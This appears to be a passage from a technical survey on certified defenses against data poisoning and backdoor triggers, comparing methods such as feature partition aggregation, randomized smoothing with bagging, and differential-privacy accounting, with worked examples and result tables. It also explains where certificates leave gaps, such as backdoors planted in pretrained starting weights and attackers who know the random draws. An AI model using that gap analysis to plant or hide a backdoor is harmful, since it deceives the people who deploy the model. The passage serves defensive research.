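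The joint guarantee is no weaker than the guarantee against either attack alone, partly because vote counting is already very pessimistic about each attack. It assumes that changing one feature of the test input can flip a model, even one trained on clean data. Analyzing the individual models could probably give a stronger guarantee against evasion alone, and the joint guarantee would then be weaker by comparison. Mohgaonkar and colleagues measured the effect of similar pessimism for label flips on CIFAR-10. By calculating how many flips each model withstands, they showed that an ensemble of 10 models withstood 26.5% more flips at the median than vote counting could prove for 1,000 models.

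The one-weight model has only one feature, so its features can't be partitioned. Suppose instead that ten sensors all measure the same quantity x, and each supplies one column to its own one-weight model. All ten models end at w = 0.75 and vote "positive" at x = 1. If ties go to "negative", the certificate is r = 4, because an attacker can completely falsify four sensors, during training and at test time, and "positive" still wins by at least 6 to 4.

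This is also the kind of attacker the threat model describes best. Someone who controls one sensor in a network, or one of several companies that each supply some columns of a shared table, can alter every row. Defenses that split the examples don't help, since they typically certify against poisoning of less than 1% of the rows. Feature partition aggregation's certificate depends on how many models are affected, so a developer who buys 12 columns from one supplier is better off putting all 12 in the same group, where the supplier controls one vote instead of up to 12.

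FPA's single budget makes its guarantee easy to state, but it can't represent every attacker. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) describes a randomized method with four separate limits, on the number of altered training examples and on the changes to their features, their labels and the test input. These limits can represent an attacker who alters every feature of a few examples, which FPA's budget cannot.

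### A run-off vote

With three or more classes, models that vote for neither of the top two classes add nothing to the certificate. A two-round vote, which Rezaei and colleagues proposed for Deep Partition Aggregation, lets them contribute. The first round picks the two classes with the most votes. In the second, every model votes for whichever of those two it scores higher. The models don't need retraining.

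Suppose 30 models cast 14 votes for class A, 10 for B and 6 for C, and ties go to the earlier letter. A simple vote certifies (14 − 10)/2 = 2 features. Now suppose that five of the six C models score A above B, and that eight of the ten B models score A above C. A wins the run-off against B by 19 to 11. The attacker has two ways to defeat A:

- **Beat A in the second round.** B is 8 votes behind, so it needs five changed models. C needs eight, since it would lose to A by 22 to 8.
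- **Keep A out of the second round.** Both B and C must overtake A in the first round. With four changed models A still has at least 10 votes, and B and C would need 11 each but have only 20 between them. With five, A can drop to 9 while B has 10 and C has 11.

The run-off therefore certifies four features, twice as many as the simple vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd compute the number for the second route with a small recursive table. The appendix mistakenly gives the table's stopping condition with "min" instead of "max". The printed version is still sound, but it would certify only two features in this example.

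### Labels

Every model is trained on all the labels, so one flipped label could change every vote. In the ten-sensor example, changing the training label from 1 to 0.6 would leave all ten weights at 0.45 and turn all ten votes negative. The basic certificate therefore does not cover an attacker who stamps a trigger on training images and also relabels them, a common way to plant a backdoor.

Hammoudeh and Lowd propose two extensions that cover flipped labels. One divides both the examples and the features, so each model trains on its own rows and its own columns. The other lets each model see its own columns of all the rows, but only its own share of the labels, and treats the remaining rows as unlabeled data. In both extensions, a flipped label reaches only one model, and the certificate bounds the total number of altered features and flipped labels. The paper reports no experiments with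 either extension.

The printed versions assign each example to a model by a function of its features and label, which the attacker can alter. Changing one column could therefore move many examples between models and affect every vote. Assigning examples by row number would close this gap, because the attacker in this threat model cannot add, remove or reorder rows.

Even with the fix, each model needs at least one feature, so there can't be more models than features, and the budget can't exceed half the number of features. On a table with 128 columns, no certificate could cover more than 64 flipped labels.

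### Experiments against randomized ablation

The main comparison is with randomized ablation, the strongest earlier defense against attackers who alter a few features. It classifies up to 100,000 copies of each input, each with only a few randomly chosen features left visible. Its certificates cover only changes to the test input, and each has up to a 0.01% chance of being wrong.

Hammoudeh and Lowd used two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and two tabular datasets, Weather and Ames. For the images, a feature is one pixel, including all its color values. The Weather task is to predict the temperature to within 3°C from about three million training examples, and the Ames task is to predict house prices to within 15% from 2,637. On both tabular tasks, the ensemble outputs the median of its models' predictions. The median is below the upper limit of the allowed range exactly when most models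 predict a value below that limit, so certifying each limit is a vote between two classes, where a run-off changes nothing.

The table shows each method at the setting that gave its best median certificate. The median counts misclassified inputs as having no certificate, so a median of 13 means that half of all test images are classified correctly and no change to 13 pixels could alter their predictions.

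| Data | Features | FPA groups | FPA median | FPA accuracy | Ablation median | Ablation accuracy | One ordinary model, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 115 | 13 | 62.4% | 10 | 64.7% | 95.4% |
| MNIST | 784 | 60 | 12 | 87.2% | 10 | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| Weather | 128 | 21 | 4 | 76.1% | 1 | 75.2% | 92.6% |
| Ames | 352 | 21 | 3 | 65.5% | 1 | 67.2% | 88.1% |

FPA certifies more features than ablation on all four datasets, and its certificates also cover the training data. With fewer groups, it can match ablation's median at higher accuracy, for example 75.0% against 64.7% on CIFAR-10 and 85.3% against 75.2% on Weather. On MNIST the lead depends on the run-off, since a simple vote reached a median of only 9. On the two tabular datasets, Weather and Ames, some of the lead comes from better models. FPA can use any kind of model and was run with boosted decision trees,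 while ablation can't use trees and was run with linear models. FPA still led when it used linear models, with medians of 3 on Weather and 2 on Ames.

Certified accuracy depends heavily on how the developer divides the pixels among the models. Neighboring pixels carry similar information, and the edges of an image carry little, so giving each model a square patch worked much worse than assigning pixels at random. The best method was to assign pixels to the models in turn, so that each model sees a sparse grid covering the whole image. With 25 groups, this raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points over random groups on CIFAR-10. Assigning pixels in turn fails if the number of groups is a multiple of the image's width, because each model then sees pixels from a single column of the image. On Weather, where the features have no spatial layout, random groups did about as well.

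Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried overlapping groups, in which each feature goes to several models. These did up to 3.5 points better than random groups on CIFAR-10 with groups of the size used for 25 models, and 0.6 points better at the size used for 115. However, they mostly did worse than the grid.

Certifying a prediction takes one forward pass per model and a count of the votes. This took 7.3 milliseconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.4 seconds for ablation, and 0.1 milliseconds on Weather, compared with 0.31 seconds. Training is slower than for ablation on images. On one consumer graphics card, the 115 CIFAR-10 models took about 17 hours to train and the ablation model took 1.7 hours, though the 115 models take about 9 minutes each and could be trained in parallel on more hardware. On Weather, training took less than 5 minutes for the 31 models and 87 minutes for ablation.

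### Other defenses against a few altered pixels

Patch defenses assume that the altered pixels form one block, such as a sticker. On CIFAR-10, FPA with 180 groups certified 41.6% of test images as correct under any change to any 24 pixels. For 24-pixel rectangles, the patch defense BagCert certified between 43.1% and 60.2%, depending on the rectangle's shape, and (de)randomized smoothing certified between 0% and 72.7%. For a 5-by-5 square, BagCert certified 60.0%, (de)randomized smoothing 57.7%, and FPA 41.0%. A developer who knows the shape of the sticker and trusts the training data is better off with a patch defense.

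An existing ordinary network can be checked directly. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He et al., 2026) splits the possible sets of altered pixels into smaller and smaller groups until it can prove each group safe. An MNIST image has about 2.4 trillion possible sets of five pixels. For five altered pixels, the method verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, and 85.9% on convolutional networks, in 151 seconds. These certificates cover only changes to the test input. FPA takes milliseconds and covers larger changes, but its guarantee applies only to its own, less accurate ensemble.

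### What thin slices of the data cost

More groups raise the largest possible certificate but leave each model with less to go on. The table shows this for the run-off vote:

| Groups | CIFAR-10: pixels per model | Accuracy | Median certificate | MNIST: pixels per model | Accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 205 | 91.8% | 2 | 157 | 99.5% | 2 |
| 25 | 41 | 78.6% | 8 | 31 | 96.1% | 10 |
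| 40 | 26 | 75.0% | 10 | 20 | 91.3% | 11 |
| 70 | 15 | 67.5% | 11 | 11 | 85.9% | 11 |
| 105 | 10 | 63.6% | 12 | 7 | 74.5% | 8 |

Some of the lost accuracy comes from splitting up features that are informative only in combination. If the label depends on whether two sensors agree, and the sensors are in different groups, no model in the ensemble can learn that relationship. FPA therefore suits highly redundant data, where many small groups of features are each enough for a reasonably accurate prediction.

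Large certificates should also be compared with a model that ignores its input, since it can't be attacked through its features. On Ames, always predicting the median price of the training houses is correct to within 15% for 31.4% of the test houses. FPA's best certified accuracy there was 32.4% against seven altered features and 31.4% against ten, so certificates of that size add almost nothing over the baseline on this dataset. FPA does better on Weather, with 35.1% certified accuracy against seven altered features, compared with 21.9% for a constant prediction.

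FPA guarantees nothing against an attacker who changes every feature, even slightly. Shifting each pixel by 10⁻⁴, a change that FullCert's intervals can handle on MNIST, affects every model, so the certificate has to count every vote as lost. Replacing a single training image has the same effect because the new image differs from the old one in nearly every column, and so does adding one image because it gives every model a new training row. FPA can therefore certify a CIFAR-10 prediction against 25 pixels altered in all 50,000 training images, or 1.25 million pixels in total, but not against the replacement of one image. For photographs collected from the web, the second attack is much more likely.

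## Randomized joint certificates as a comparison

PECAN and feature partition aggregation limit an attacker by fixing in advance which data each model uses. Randomized smoothing instead adds random noise to the training data and the test input, trains a model on the noisy data, records its prediction, and repeats this many times. The final prediction is the class with the most votes. A small change to the data barely alters the distribution of noisy datasets, so it can shift the vote shares only by a limited amount. The certificate therefore works for any training procedure and needs no bounds on layers or gradients.

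### How far an attacker can shift the votes

The idea comes from work on adversarial examples, where the model is fixed and only the test input is noisy. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every feature, and the model answers "positive" on a share p of the noisy copies. An attacker who moves the input by a straight-line distance ρ moves the center of the noise by ρ. The attacker gains most if a flat boundary at right angles to the move separates the positive answers from the rest. For such a model the share of positive answers falls to

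Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ρ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The positive answers keep their majority as long as ρ is below σ·Φ⁻¹(p). For p = 0.9 this radius is 1.28σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no certificate based on the vote shares alone can do better.

The randomized smoothing argument works for any function of noisy data. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) applies it to training and prediction together, treating the training features, training labels and test input as a single noisy input. The bound therefore covers backdoors that take effect only when both the training data and the test input are changed. The drawback is that each vote requires training a new model.

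In the one-weight model with two steps of size 0.5, the output is 0.75·y·x. Suppose the developer adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to both the label and the test input. The trained model then predicts "positive" in 99.46% of draws, which gives a combined radius of 0.255. If the attacker changes the label by 0.1, the certificate still covers changes to the test input of up to √(0.255² − 0.1²) = 0.234. For the same label change, the true limit for the test input is 0.259, and FullCert's intervals certify up to 0.143.

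### Where the chance of error enters

Finding the exact vote share would take infinitely many draws, so the developer usually counts the votes in a finite sample and computes a lower limit that is below the true share with, say, 99.9% confidence. The certificate is false only if, by chance, this limit is above the true share.

In the one-weight model, about 54 of 10,000 trained models would vote wrong. At 99.9% confidence, this proves that the true share of correct votes is at least about 99.2%, and using this bound lowers the certified test shift from 0.234 to 0.219.

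Sampling also limits the radius. If all of 1,000 sampled models agree, the developer has proved that at least 99.3% of models would agree, and can certify a radius of at most 2.46σ. With 10,000 unanimous models, the maximum is 3.2σ. More noise raises this limit but makes the models worse.

### From two pixels to BagFlip

Wang and colleagues tested their method on handwritten 1s and 7s, with 100 training images and every pixel set to black or white. Their noise kept each pixel and label with probability 0.9 and flipped it otherwise. They trained 10,000 two-layer networks and certified 36% of 1,000 test images as correct against any two changes among the roughly 79,000 training pixels, training labels and test image pixels. They concluded that the approach was feasible in theory but of limited use with existing kinds of noise.

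The budget is so small because of the choice of noise. Changing one pixel makes some noisy datasets nine times as likely (0.9/0.1), and changing three makes some 729 times as likely. By the same worst-case argument as above, a certificate needs a vote share above 94.4% for one change, 99.4% for two and 99.931% for three. Even a unanimous vote of 10,000 models falls just short of proving the share needed for three at 99.9% confidence, so no image could have had a budget of three.

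In RAB, published in 2023, Weber and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the whole training set. Their certificate holds up to a bound on the total Euclidean distance by which the attacker moves the data. If the attacker moves m examples by ε each, the total is ε√m. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* lists RAB among the methods whose guarantees don't cover joint changes to training and test data.

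BagFlip, the baseline in the PECAN experiments, combines bagging with noise. Each model trains on a small random sample of the data, so few of its training examples are poisoned, and the noise randomly flips features and labels in that sample. The certificate covers attacks that stay within limits on the number of training examples altered, the number of features altered in each, and the number of features altered in the test input.

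BagFlip and FullCert certify predictions against different attackers, and neither certificate covers the other's attacker. FullCert's attacker shifts every pixel of every image slightly, so BagFlip has to count every feature of every example as changed and can certify nothing. BagFlip's attacker can turn a black pixel white, a change 10,000 times the radius that FullCert handled on handwritten digits. Lorenz and colleagues therefore say that the methods differ in threat model as well as in certainty. BagFlip also trains 1,000 models, while FullCert trains one.

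### Privacy accounting across training and testing

These methods each needed a new proof for their particular noise. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues looked for a general way to combine any training noise with any test noise, and found it in differential privacy. An algorithm is differentially private if adding or removing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any outcome. Formally, for every set of outcomes B and neighboring datasets X and X′,

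P(B given X) ≤ e^ε · P(B given X′) + δ

Robustness to poisoning needs the same property as differential privacy, with the attacker's changes in place of one person's record. A single pair (ε, δ) describes an algorithm only roughly. The *privacy profile*, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε, keeps everything the certificate needs. Existing software can combine the profiles of the training procedure and the test noise, and the combined profile gives the largest possible shift in the votes.

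For an ensemble trained on separate parts of the data, the combination has an exact formula. Think of each vote as picking one of N parts at random, adding Gaussian noise to the test input, and asking the model trained on that part. If the attacker has changed R parts, a share q = R/N of the votes is lost. In the worst case all of them used to go to the leader. The leader then has at least (p − q)/(1 − q) of the votes from the unchanged parts, and needs 1/(2(1 − q)) of them to keep half of the total. The test noise has to protect only this difference, so the certified radius is

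ρ = σ · [Φ⁻¹((p − q)/(1 − q)) − Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − q)))]

With 100 parts and a leading share of 0.9:

| Changed parts | Leader's share of unchanged parts, at worst | Share needed | Certified test radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 50.0% | 1.28σ |
| 10 | 88.9% | 55.6% | 1.08σ |
| 20 | 87.5% | 62.5% | 0.83σ |
| 30 | 85.7% | 71.4% | 0.50σ |
| 40 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0 |

The first ten changed parts reduce the radius by 0.20σ and the last ten by 0.50σ, so a developer can certify against a small amount of poisoning without losing much of the test radius.

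Saxena and colleagues state the result for R changed examples, including substitutions, which is correct if each change affects one part. Rose and Oprea point out that under hashing, one substitution can affect two parts. Ten substitutions can therefore affect 20 parts, which reduces the radius from 1.08σ to 0.83σ.

The formula needs no evasion certifier, so the networks can be larger than PECAN's. Saxena and colleagues used ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large public photo collection, so the certificates assume that nobody poisoned ImageNet.

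They also certified models trained with DP-SGD, the standard private version of gradient descent. At each step, DP-SGD picks a random batch, shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a maximum length, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. They used a maximum length of 1, noise of standard deviation σ = 3 and batches of about 128. They observed that, with these settings, one step has nearly the same effect as adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ/γ, where γ is the chance that a given example enters the batch.

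This approximation allows a rough estimate for CIFAR-10. Over ten passes through the data, each example that the attacker adds or removes shifts the result by about 0.053 standard deviations. Training and test shifts combine like the sides of a right triangle, so a prediction with p = 0.9 is safe if

√((0.053·R)² + (ρ/σ)²) < 1.28

This allows about 24 added or removed images out of 50,000 without a test change, and about 15 with a test change of σ. For the same vote share, the ensemble with 100 parts withstands up to 40 changes without a test change, and 13 with a test change of σ.

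The effect of poisoning here grows with the square root of the number of steps, whereas it grew by half at every step in FullCert's intervals for the one-weight model. Random noise partly cancels over many steps, but interval bounds use the worst case at each one. Longer training still weakens the certificate, as Saxena and colleagues found when they increased the number of passes.

In their poisoning-only experiments, the new accounting certified more than the earlier analysis of DP-SGD by Liu and colleagues (2023). They also found an error in that analysis, which assumed that R altered examples can move the summed gradient no further than one altered example can. The correct limit is R times the limit for one example.

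In the joint experiments, the attacker can add or remove up to R training images and also move the test image. Saxena and colleagues ran these with DP-SGD and with partition ensembles of 100 models (130 on MNIST). In another experiment, the attacker moves R training images by up to δ each and test images by up to 0.2, and the developer adds noise of 0.2 to the training images as well. The bound for this case, as printed, appears to have a gap. Its proof treats the changes to the R images as one shift of size δ, but R images that each move by δ produce a joint shift of δ√R. The certificates for large R may therefore overstate robustness.

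### A map over four limits

Rose and Oprea add noise to the data and assume nothing about the training algorithm, whereas DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients. They set four limits on the attacker: the number of altered examples, and the size of the changes to features (ε here), labels, and the test input (ε′ here). The attacker can replace examples but not insert or delete them. Most certificates give only the largest safe value of a single limit. Rose and Oprea instead compute the region of all safe combinations, because raising one limit usually lowers the safe values of the others.

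The developer draws a small bag of k examples, adds noise to their features and possibly their labels, trains a model, and classifies a noisy copy of the test input. The certificate must bound how much the attack can change the distribution of the noisy data. Rose and Oprea measure this change with f-divergences. An f-divergence applies a convex function f to the ratio of each outcome's probabilities with and without the attack, then averages the results. One family of f-divergences, the hockey-stick divergences, contains the same information as a privacy profile.

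For a given kind of noise, only the number s of altered examples in the bag matters. This makes the calculation feasible, since n training examples give nᵏ possible bags, too many to treat separately. The framework bounds the divergence for each s from 0 to k and averages these bounds, weighted by the probability of each s. With Gaussian noise, changing s examples by ε each and the test input by ε′ shifts the noisy data by √(s·ε² + ε′²)/σ standard deviations.

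Suppose a bag contains 100 MNIST images, the noise has standard deviation 0.5, and the leading class wins the vote 90% to 10%. If the attacker can replace images completely, a bag with one poisoned image counts as a lost vote, and the certificate covers 0.51% of the training set. If the attacker can move each altered image by at most 1, the largest shift from one altered image is two standard deviations, and the noisy distributions of the clean and altered bags overlap by about a third. The certificate then covers at least 0.77%. At a limit of 2, the largest shift is four standard deviations, the overlap is only 5%, and the certificate covers about 0.53%.

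Rose and Oprea found the same pattern with this configuration. Limiting the movement to 1 substantially increased the certified budget, but limiting it to 2 gave nearly the same result as no limit. Stronger noise would cover larger movements but make the models less accurate. Rose and Oprea suggest plain bagging against attackers who can make larger movements.

Their experiments used 10,000 models on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, and also included two-class versions of both datasets. In the backdoor runs on handwritten 1s and 7s, the attacker could move each altered training image and the test image by up to 1. Their method certified more than 45% of test images with 2% of the training set poisoned, while RAB certified essentially none once more than 0.5% was poisoned.

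Bagging accounts for the difference by reducing the shift that the noise has to cover. Two percent of the 13,007 training images is 260, so with the test change, RAB's noise has to cover a total shift of about √261 ≈ 16. A bag of 100 contains two poisoned images on average, which with the test change give a shift of √3 ≈ 1.7. The noise in these runs was 0.75 or 1, and with 10,000 votes, the certificate can't cover a shift of much more than three standard deviations.

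Label noise improved on plain bagging only in the two-class tasks. With strong noise on both features and labels, some certificates on 1s and 7s covered 3.5% of the training set. With ten classes, label noise did more harm than good, which makes sense because the model can learn what an image shows only from its label.

The framework reproduces BagFlip's certificates exactly but computes them faster, because the computation time no longer grows with the cube of the number of features. It also shows a source of looseness in BagFlip's certificates, which assume a classifier that uses information about which examples are in its bag. BagFlip's classifiers don't use that information, so they may be more robust than the certificates prove.

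### What certainty is worth

If a 0.1% failure probability applied to each prediction separately, a million certified predictions could include about a thousand false certificates. Wang and colleagues and Rose and Oprea instead divide the 0.1% among all the test inputs, so that the whole test set has a 0.1% chance of containing any false certificate. This weakens the certificates only slightly. With a million inputs, 10,000 unanimous models can still certify 2.87σ, compared with 3.2σ for a single input. But the developer must choose the number of inputs in advance.

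A randomized certificate applies to the ideal vote over infinitely many draws, whereas FullCert and PECAN certify the actual trained models. The developer of a randomized defense deploys only a finite sample of those draws. If the vote is close, a sample drawn on the attacked data can give a different prediction even when the ideal vote doesn't change.

Randomized certificates also require the random draws to be kept secret. An attacker who knows which examples will enter which bags can place the poison where it has the most effect, and the vote shares are then no longer a fair sample. The developer should therefore make the draws after the data are fixed. FullCert and AGT don't need this secrecy, and an auditor can rerun the calculation and get the same answer.

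For methods that follow a single model through training, this certainty has so far limited the models and attacks they can cover. FullCert's joint results are for networks of about three layers. On images of the digits 1 and 7, its radius of 10⁻⁴ per pixel lets each image move a Euclidean distance of at most 0.0028, while Rose and Oprea allow a distance of 1, about 360 times as far. But FullCert covers an attacker who alters all the images, while Rose and Oprea's certificate covers one who alters a few percent.

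Determinism alone doesn't explain the gap, because PECAN is also deterministic and withstands complete replacement of some examples, but its approach produces weaker models. The randomized methods require many training runs. Rose and Oprea could train 10,000 networks because each one was small and trained on at most 300 images. A developer whose model takes weeks to train could not do the same, and would find a certificate from a single run far more useful if its bounds could be made tight enough.

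## Comparing the cases: threat models, looseness and the price of a joint guarantee

The table compares the nine main methods. "Slightly" means that each feature may change by at most a small fixed amount, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise that randomized methods add.

| Method | Allowed training changes | Allowed test changes | Joint case | What it certifies | Largest experiment | Attack size certified |
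|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullCert | Every input, slightly | Every feature, slightly | Run | One ordinary network | Three-layer network, handwritten 1s and 7s | 10⁻⁴ per pixel in training and test: 60% certified accuracy |
| AGT | Up to n examples per batch, by small shifts, removal or replacement | Every feature, slightly | Run once | One ordinary network | Dense layers of a steering network | 0.009 per pixel at test time: below 50%, even without poisoning |
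| MIBP-Cert | Anything that linear, bilinear or yes-or-no constraints can describe | None | Not run | One ordinary network | Small networks on tabular data | 0.01 per feature: 81.4% (poisoning only) |
| Exact program | Up to n examples in the dataset | None so far | Described only | One ordinary model | Linear model, 320 examples | 5 of 100 labels flipped, worst case known exactly (poisoning only) |
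| QPCert | Features of listed untrusted examples | Same size of change | Run | One infinitely wide network | Graph with 4,660 nodes, 20 labelled | 10% of unlabelled nodes moved by about 0.1 (poisoning only) |
| PECAN | Inserted, deleted or altered examples | One or a few features by any amount, or all slightly | Run | Ensemble of 50 to 3,000 | Small networks, 600,000 programs | 600 altered programs and a trigger: 42.4% |
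| Feature partition aggregation (FPA) | Up to r features in every example | Shares the same r | Covered automatically | Ensemble of 5 to 180 | CIFAR-10, and 3 million weather records | 13 of 1,024 pixels for half of CIFAR-10 images |
| Saxena and colleagues | Up to R examples added or removed | Straight-line shift | Run | Randomized vote | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 10 of 100 parts and a shift of 1.08σ, calculated for a 90% vote |
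| Rose and Oprea | A limited number of examples, each moved a limited distance | Straight-line shift | Run | Randomized vote of 1,000 to 10,000 models | CIFAR-10 | 2% of 1s and 7s, and the test image, each moved by 1: over 45% |

### Which certificates can be ranked

The figures in the last column don't rank the methods, because FullCert's 60% and PECAN's 42.4% come from tests with different attackers, data and models. Lorenz and colleagues likewise conclude that FullCert and the randomized method BagFlip can't be compared directly, because their threat models differ, BagFlip works only on features with a fixed set of possible values, and it replaces the ordinary model with an ensemble whose predictions differ.

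Two certificates can be ranked fairly only if one covers an attacker who can do everything the other's attacker can. Converting between norms sometimes makes such a comparison possible. Rose and Oprea use the fact that if each of d features moves by at most ε, the example moves a Euclidean distance of at most ε√d. A certificate for that distance therefore also covers an attacker limited to ε per feature. No conversion gives a useful limit on the number of changed features, because an attacker can change every feature slightly.

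For FullCert's experiment on 1s and 7s, the conversion favors the randomized method. A change of 10⁻⁴ in each of 784 pixels moves an image by at most 0.0028. If every image moves that far, a bag of 100 training images plus the test image moves by at most 0.028, which is 0.056 standard deviations at a noise level of 0.5. By the Gaussian formula, a true vote share of just over 52% is then enough to certify the prediction. Bagging with noise would therefore certify nearly every correct prediction against FullCert's attacker, even though this attacker alters all the training data. Converting in the other direction does not work, because a box that contains every shift of length 1 has to let each pixel take any value, and FullCert's intervals could certify nothing in it. FullCert's advantages are that its certificate holds with certainty and applies to one ordinary network instead of a vote among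 thousands.

### Where each method loses precision

In a label-flipping experiment, Sosnin and colleagues compared interval, linear and exact bounds. Plain intervals gave a total parameter width of 339.7, and the exact calculation over all 14 training steps gave 15.3. Solving each step exactly but keeping only an interval for each parameter between steps gave 198.5. So about 44% of the excess over the exact width came from interval arithmetic ignoring dependencies within a step, and about 56% came from reducing the parameters to separate intervals between steps.

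The boxes omit the relations between parameters and the attacker's earlier choices, so the analysis allows an attacker limited to one flipped label to flip a different label at every step.

Taking the worst case separately for each parameter adds further looseness at prediction time, which only the exact program removes.

Voting methods have a different problem, which does not grow with the length of training. PECAN counts every uncertified vote for the rival class, and both PECAN and FPA assume a model's vote is lost as soon as the attacker touches its data. Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining their parameter bounds with ensembles, which could reduce this looseness. If a bound proved that each model keeps its vote after any one example in its part is poisoned, the attacker would need at least two examples per vote, and an ensemble certified for r insertions or deletions would withstand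 2r + 1. For a joint certificate, each model's bound would also have to cover the trigger.

Randomized certificates are often exact in the narrow sense that no certificate using only the vote shares could be better. But Rose and Oprea point out that their method uses nothing about the dataset or the learning algorithm. The worst case it guards against may be a strange classifier that no real training run would produce.

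### Attacks as a check from the other side

When a method fails to certify a prediction, either its bound is loose or the prediction is fragile. If an attack finds an allowed dataset and an allowed test input that together flip the prediction, the prediction is fragile and no sound method can certify it. A failed attack leaves both explanations possible.

In the one-weight model, with a label shift of 0.1 and a test shift of 0.25, FullCert cannot certify the prediction although no attack flips it, so the bound is loose. If the test shift rises to 0.3, an attack does flip the prediction, so even a tighter bound could not certify it.

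For larger models, the attack is rarely the strongest possible one, so any remaining gap could come from a weak attack or a loose certificate, and nobody can tell which. Gosch and colleagues' gradient attack nearly matched QPCert's certificates at small radii, so the certificates must be nearly tight there, but it left a gap at larger radii. The attack on AGT's electricity model chose its victims at random, so it provides little evidence about how loose the bounds are.

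With a trigger of three features, PECAN certified 29.5% of the triggered malware correctly. When it was not allowed to abstain, it misclassified 25.5%, apparently with the same trigger. That leaves roughly 45% that it classified correctly but could not certify. A stronger attack might flip some of these predictions, and a tighter certifier might certify others.

The main experiments on FullCert and MIBP-Cert include no attacks, so it is unclear how much of their lost accuracy a real poisoner could cause. The exact program avoids this problem because its solver produces an attack and a bound in the same run. Sosnin and colleagues note that any existing poisoning attack can also give the solver a starting solution, so better attacks would shorten the search.

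Checking a joint certificate requires an attack that chooses the training data and the trigger together. Pang and colleagues optimized a poisoned model and an adversarial input jointly, but they altered the model directly. Their attack would show a prediction to be fragile only if training on some allowed dataset produced that model.

### What the second attack costs

Measuring the price of a joint guarantee requires holding one limit fixed while changing the other, which few have done. FullCert's main runs use equal radii, QPCert's two settings also differ in how they treat the test nodes during training, and nobody has run MIBP-Cert or the exact program with a changing test input.

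AGT's retinal scan experiment comes closest. Most of its loss in certified accuracy came from the test-time attack, which pushed certified accuracy below 50% before any poisoning.

For single predictions, the methods can be compared on one measure. The attacker uses half of the largest amount of poisoning that a method certifies when the test input is fixed, and we measure what share of the largest certified test change is left. This share would be 50% if the two attacks simply drew on one shared budget.

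| Case | Half the poisoning limit | Test limit without poisoning | Test limit left | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-weight model, true values | Label shift of 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 60% |
| One-weight model, FullCert | Label shift of 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.143 | 43% |
| Ensemble of 100 models with noisy test input, 90% vote | 20 parts | 1.28σ | 0.83σ | 65% |
| Private training on CIFAR-10 with noisy test input, 90% vote, approximate | 12 images | 1.28σ | 1.11σ | 87% |
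| FPA, attacker changes different features at test time | r/2 features | r | r/2 | 50% |
| FPA, attacker changes the same features | r/2 features | r | r | 100% |

In the one-weight model, more than 50% of the true test radius remains when half the poisoning budget is used, because poisoning that shrinks the weight also reduces the effect of a change to the input. FullCert's multiplication rule always assumes that the product of the two changes helps the attacker, which pushes the share below 50%. Private training keeps 87% because shifts in independent Gaussian noise combine like the two shorter sides of a right triangle.

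These figures describe predictions with a particular margin, and certified accuracy over a whole test set could fall by more or less. They also leave out looseness that appears only in the joint case. In the earlier example of a support vector machine with one training example, the true limit is the same with or without test changes, so the entire drop in QPCert's certified limit, from 1 to 0.414, comes from looseness in the bounds.

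How much PECAN's guarantee shrinks when it also covers a trigger depends on its evasion certifier. In the example with 50 models, the guarantee tolerated one fewer changed part for each uncertified vote for the leader, and it would not shrink if the certifier succeeded on all 50.

A joint guarantee is harder to get from bagging with noise because a change to the test image affects every vote, while poisoned images reach only some of the bags. With noise of 0.5 and 90% of the vote, bagging certifies a prediction against poisoning of at least 0.77% of the MNIST training images if each moves by at most 1. If the test image can also move by 1, the certificate disappears even with clean training data, because the test radius is only 0.64. The developer has to add more noise, but even at a level of 0.75, the vote share must exceed about 91% before the certificate can cover any poisoning.

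FPA's certified limit is the same for either attack alone and for both together. On the Ames house prices, FPA also did better than randomized ablation, which covers test changes but not poisoning. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that FPA with 11 groups had an accuracy of 78.5% and a median certificate of two features. Randomized ablation never had a median above one feature, and its accuracy at that median was at most 67.6%. But FPA was less accurate than an undivided model, which reached 88.1%. With 51 groups, FPA's accuracy fell to 47.1%, so more than half the houses had no correct prediction to certify.

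### Seeds, settings and starting weights

FullCert, AGT, MIBP-Cert and the exact program each certify one training run with a fixed seed and data order. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because a developer normally deploys one model from one run. The certificate shows that the run would have given the same prediction on clean data.

Sosnin and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot affect the learning rate, the batch size or the number of steps, but in practice developers tune these on data that may be poisoned. Gosch and colleagues, for instance, chose QPCert's settings on real graphs by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the labelled data and tests on the rest. Their certificates then treat the chosen settings as fixed. They found that the penalty constant C hardly affected accuracy but strongly affected robustness, so a poisoner who influenced the choice of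 C could make the model much less robust.

The same problem arises if a developer tries several seeds and keeps the one with the best certified accuracy. Each certificate still holds for its own seed, but the developer might have picked a different seed with clean data. The developer can avoid this by choosing seeds and settings on a small trusted dataset or before looking at the data.

Starting weights leave a bigger gap in the guarantee. FullCert's best results begin from 100 clean examples, AGT's image experiments fine-tune a trusted network, and Saxena and colleagues start from a network trained on ImageNet. If the supplier of those weights planted a backdoor, the certificate covers only the later training. The calculation may even certify the backdoor's effect as stable, since changing the later training data doesn't remove it.

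### Attacks that aim at the certifier

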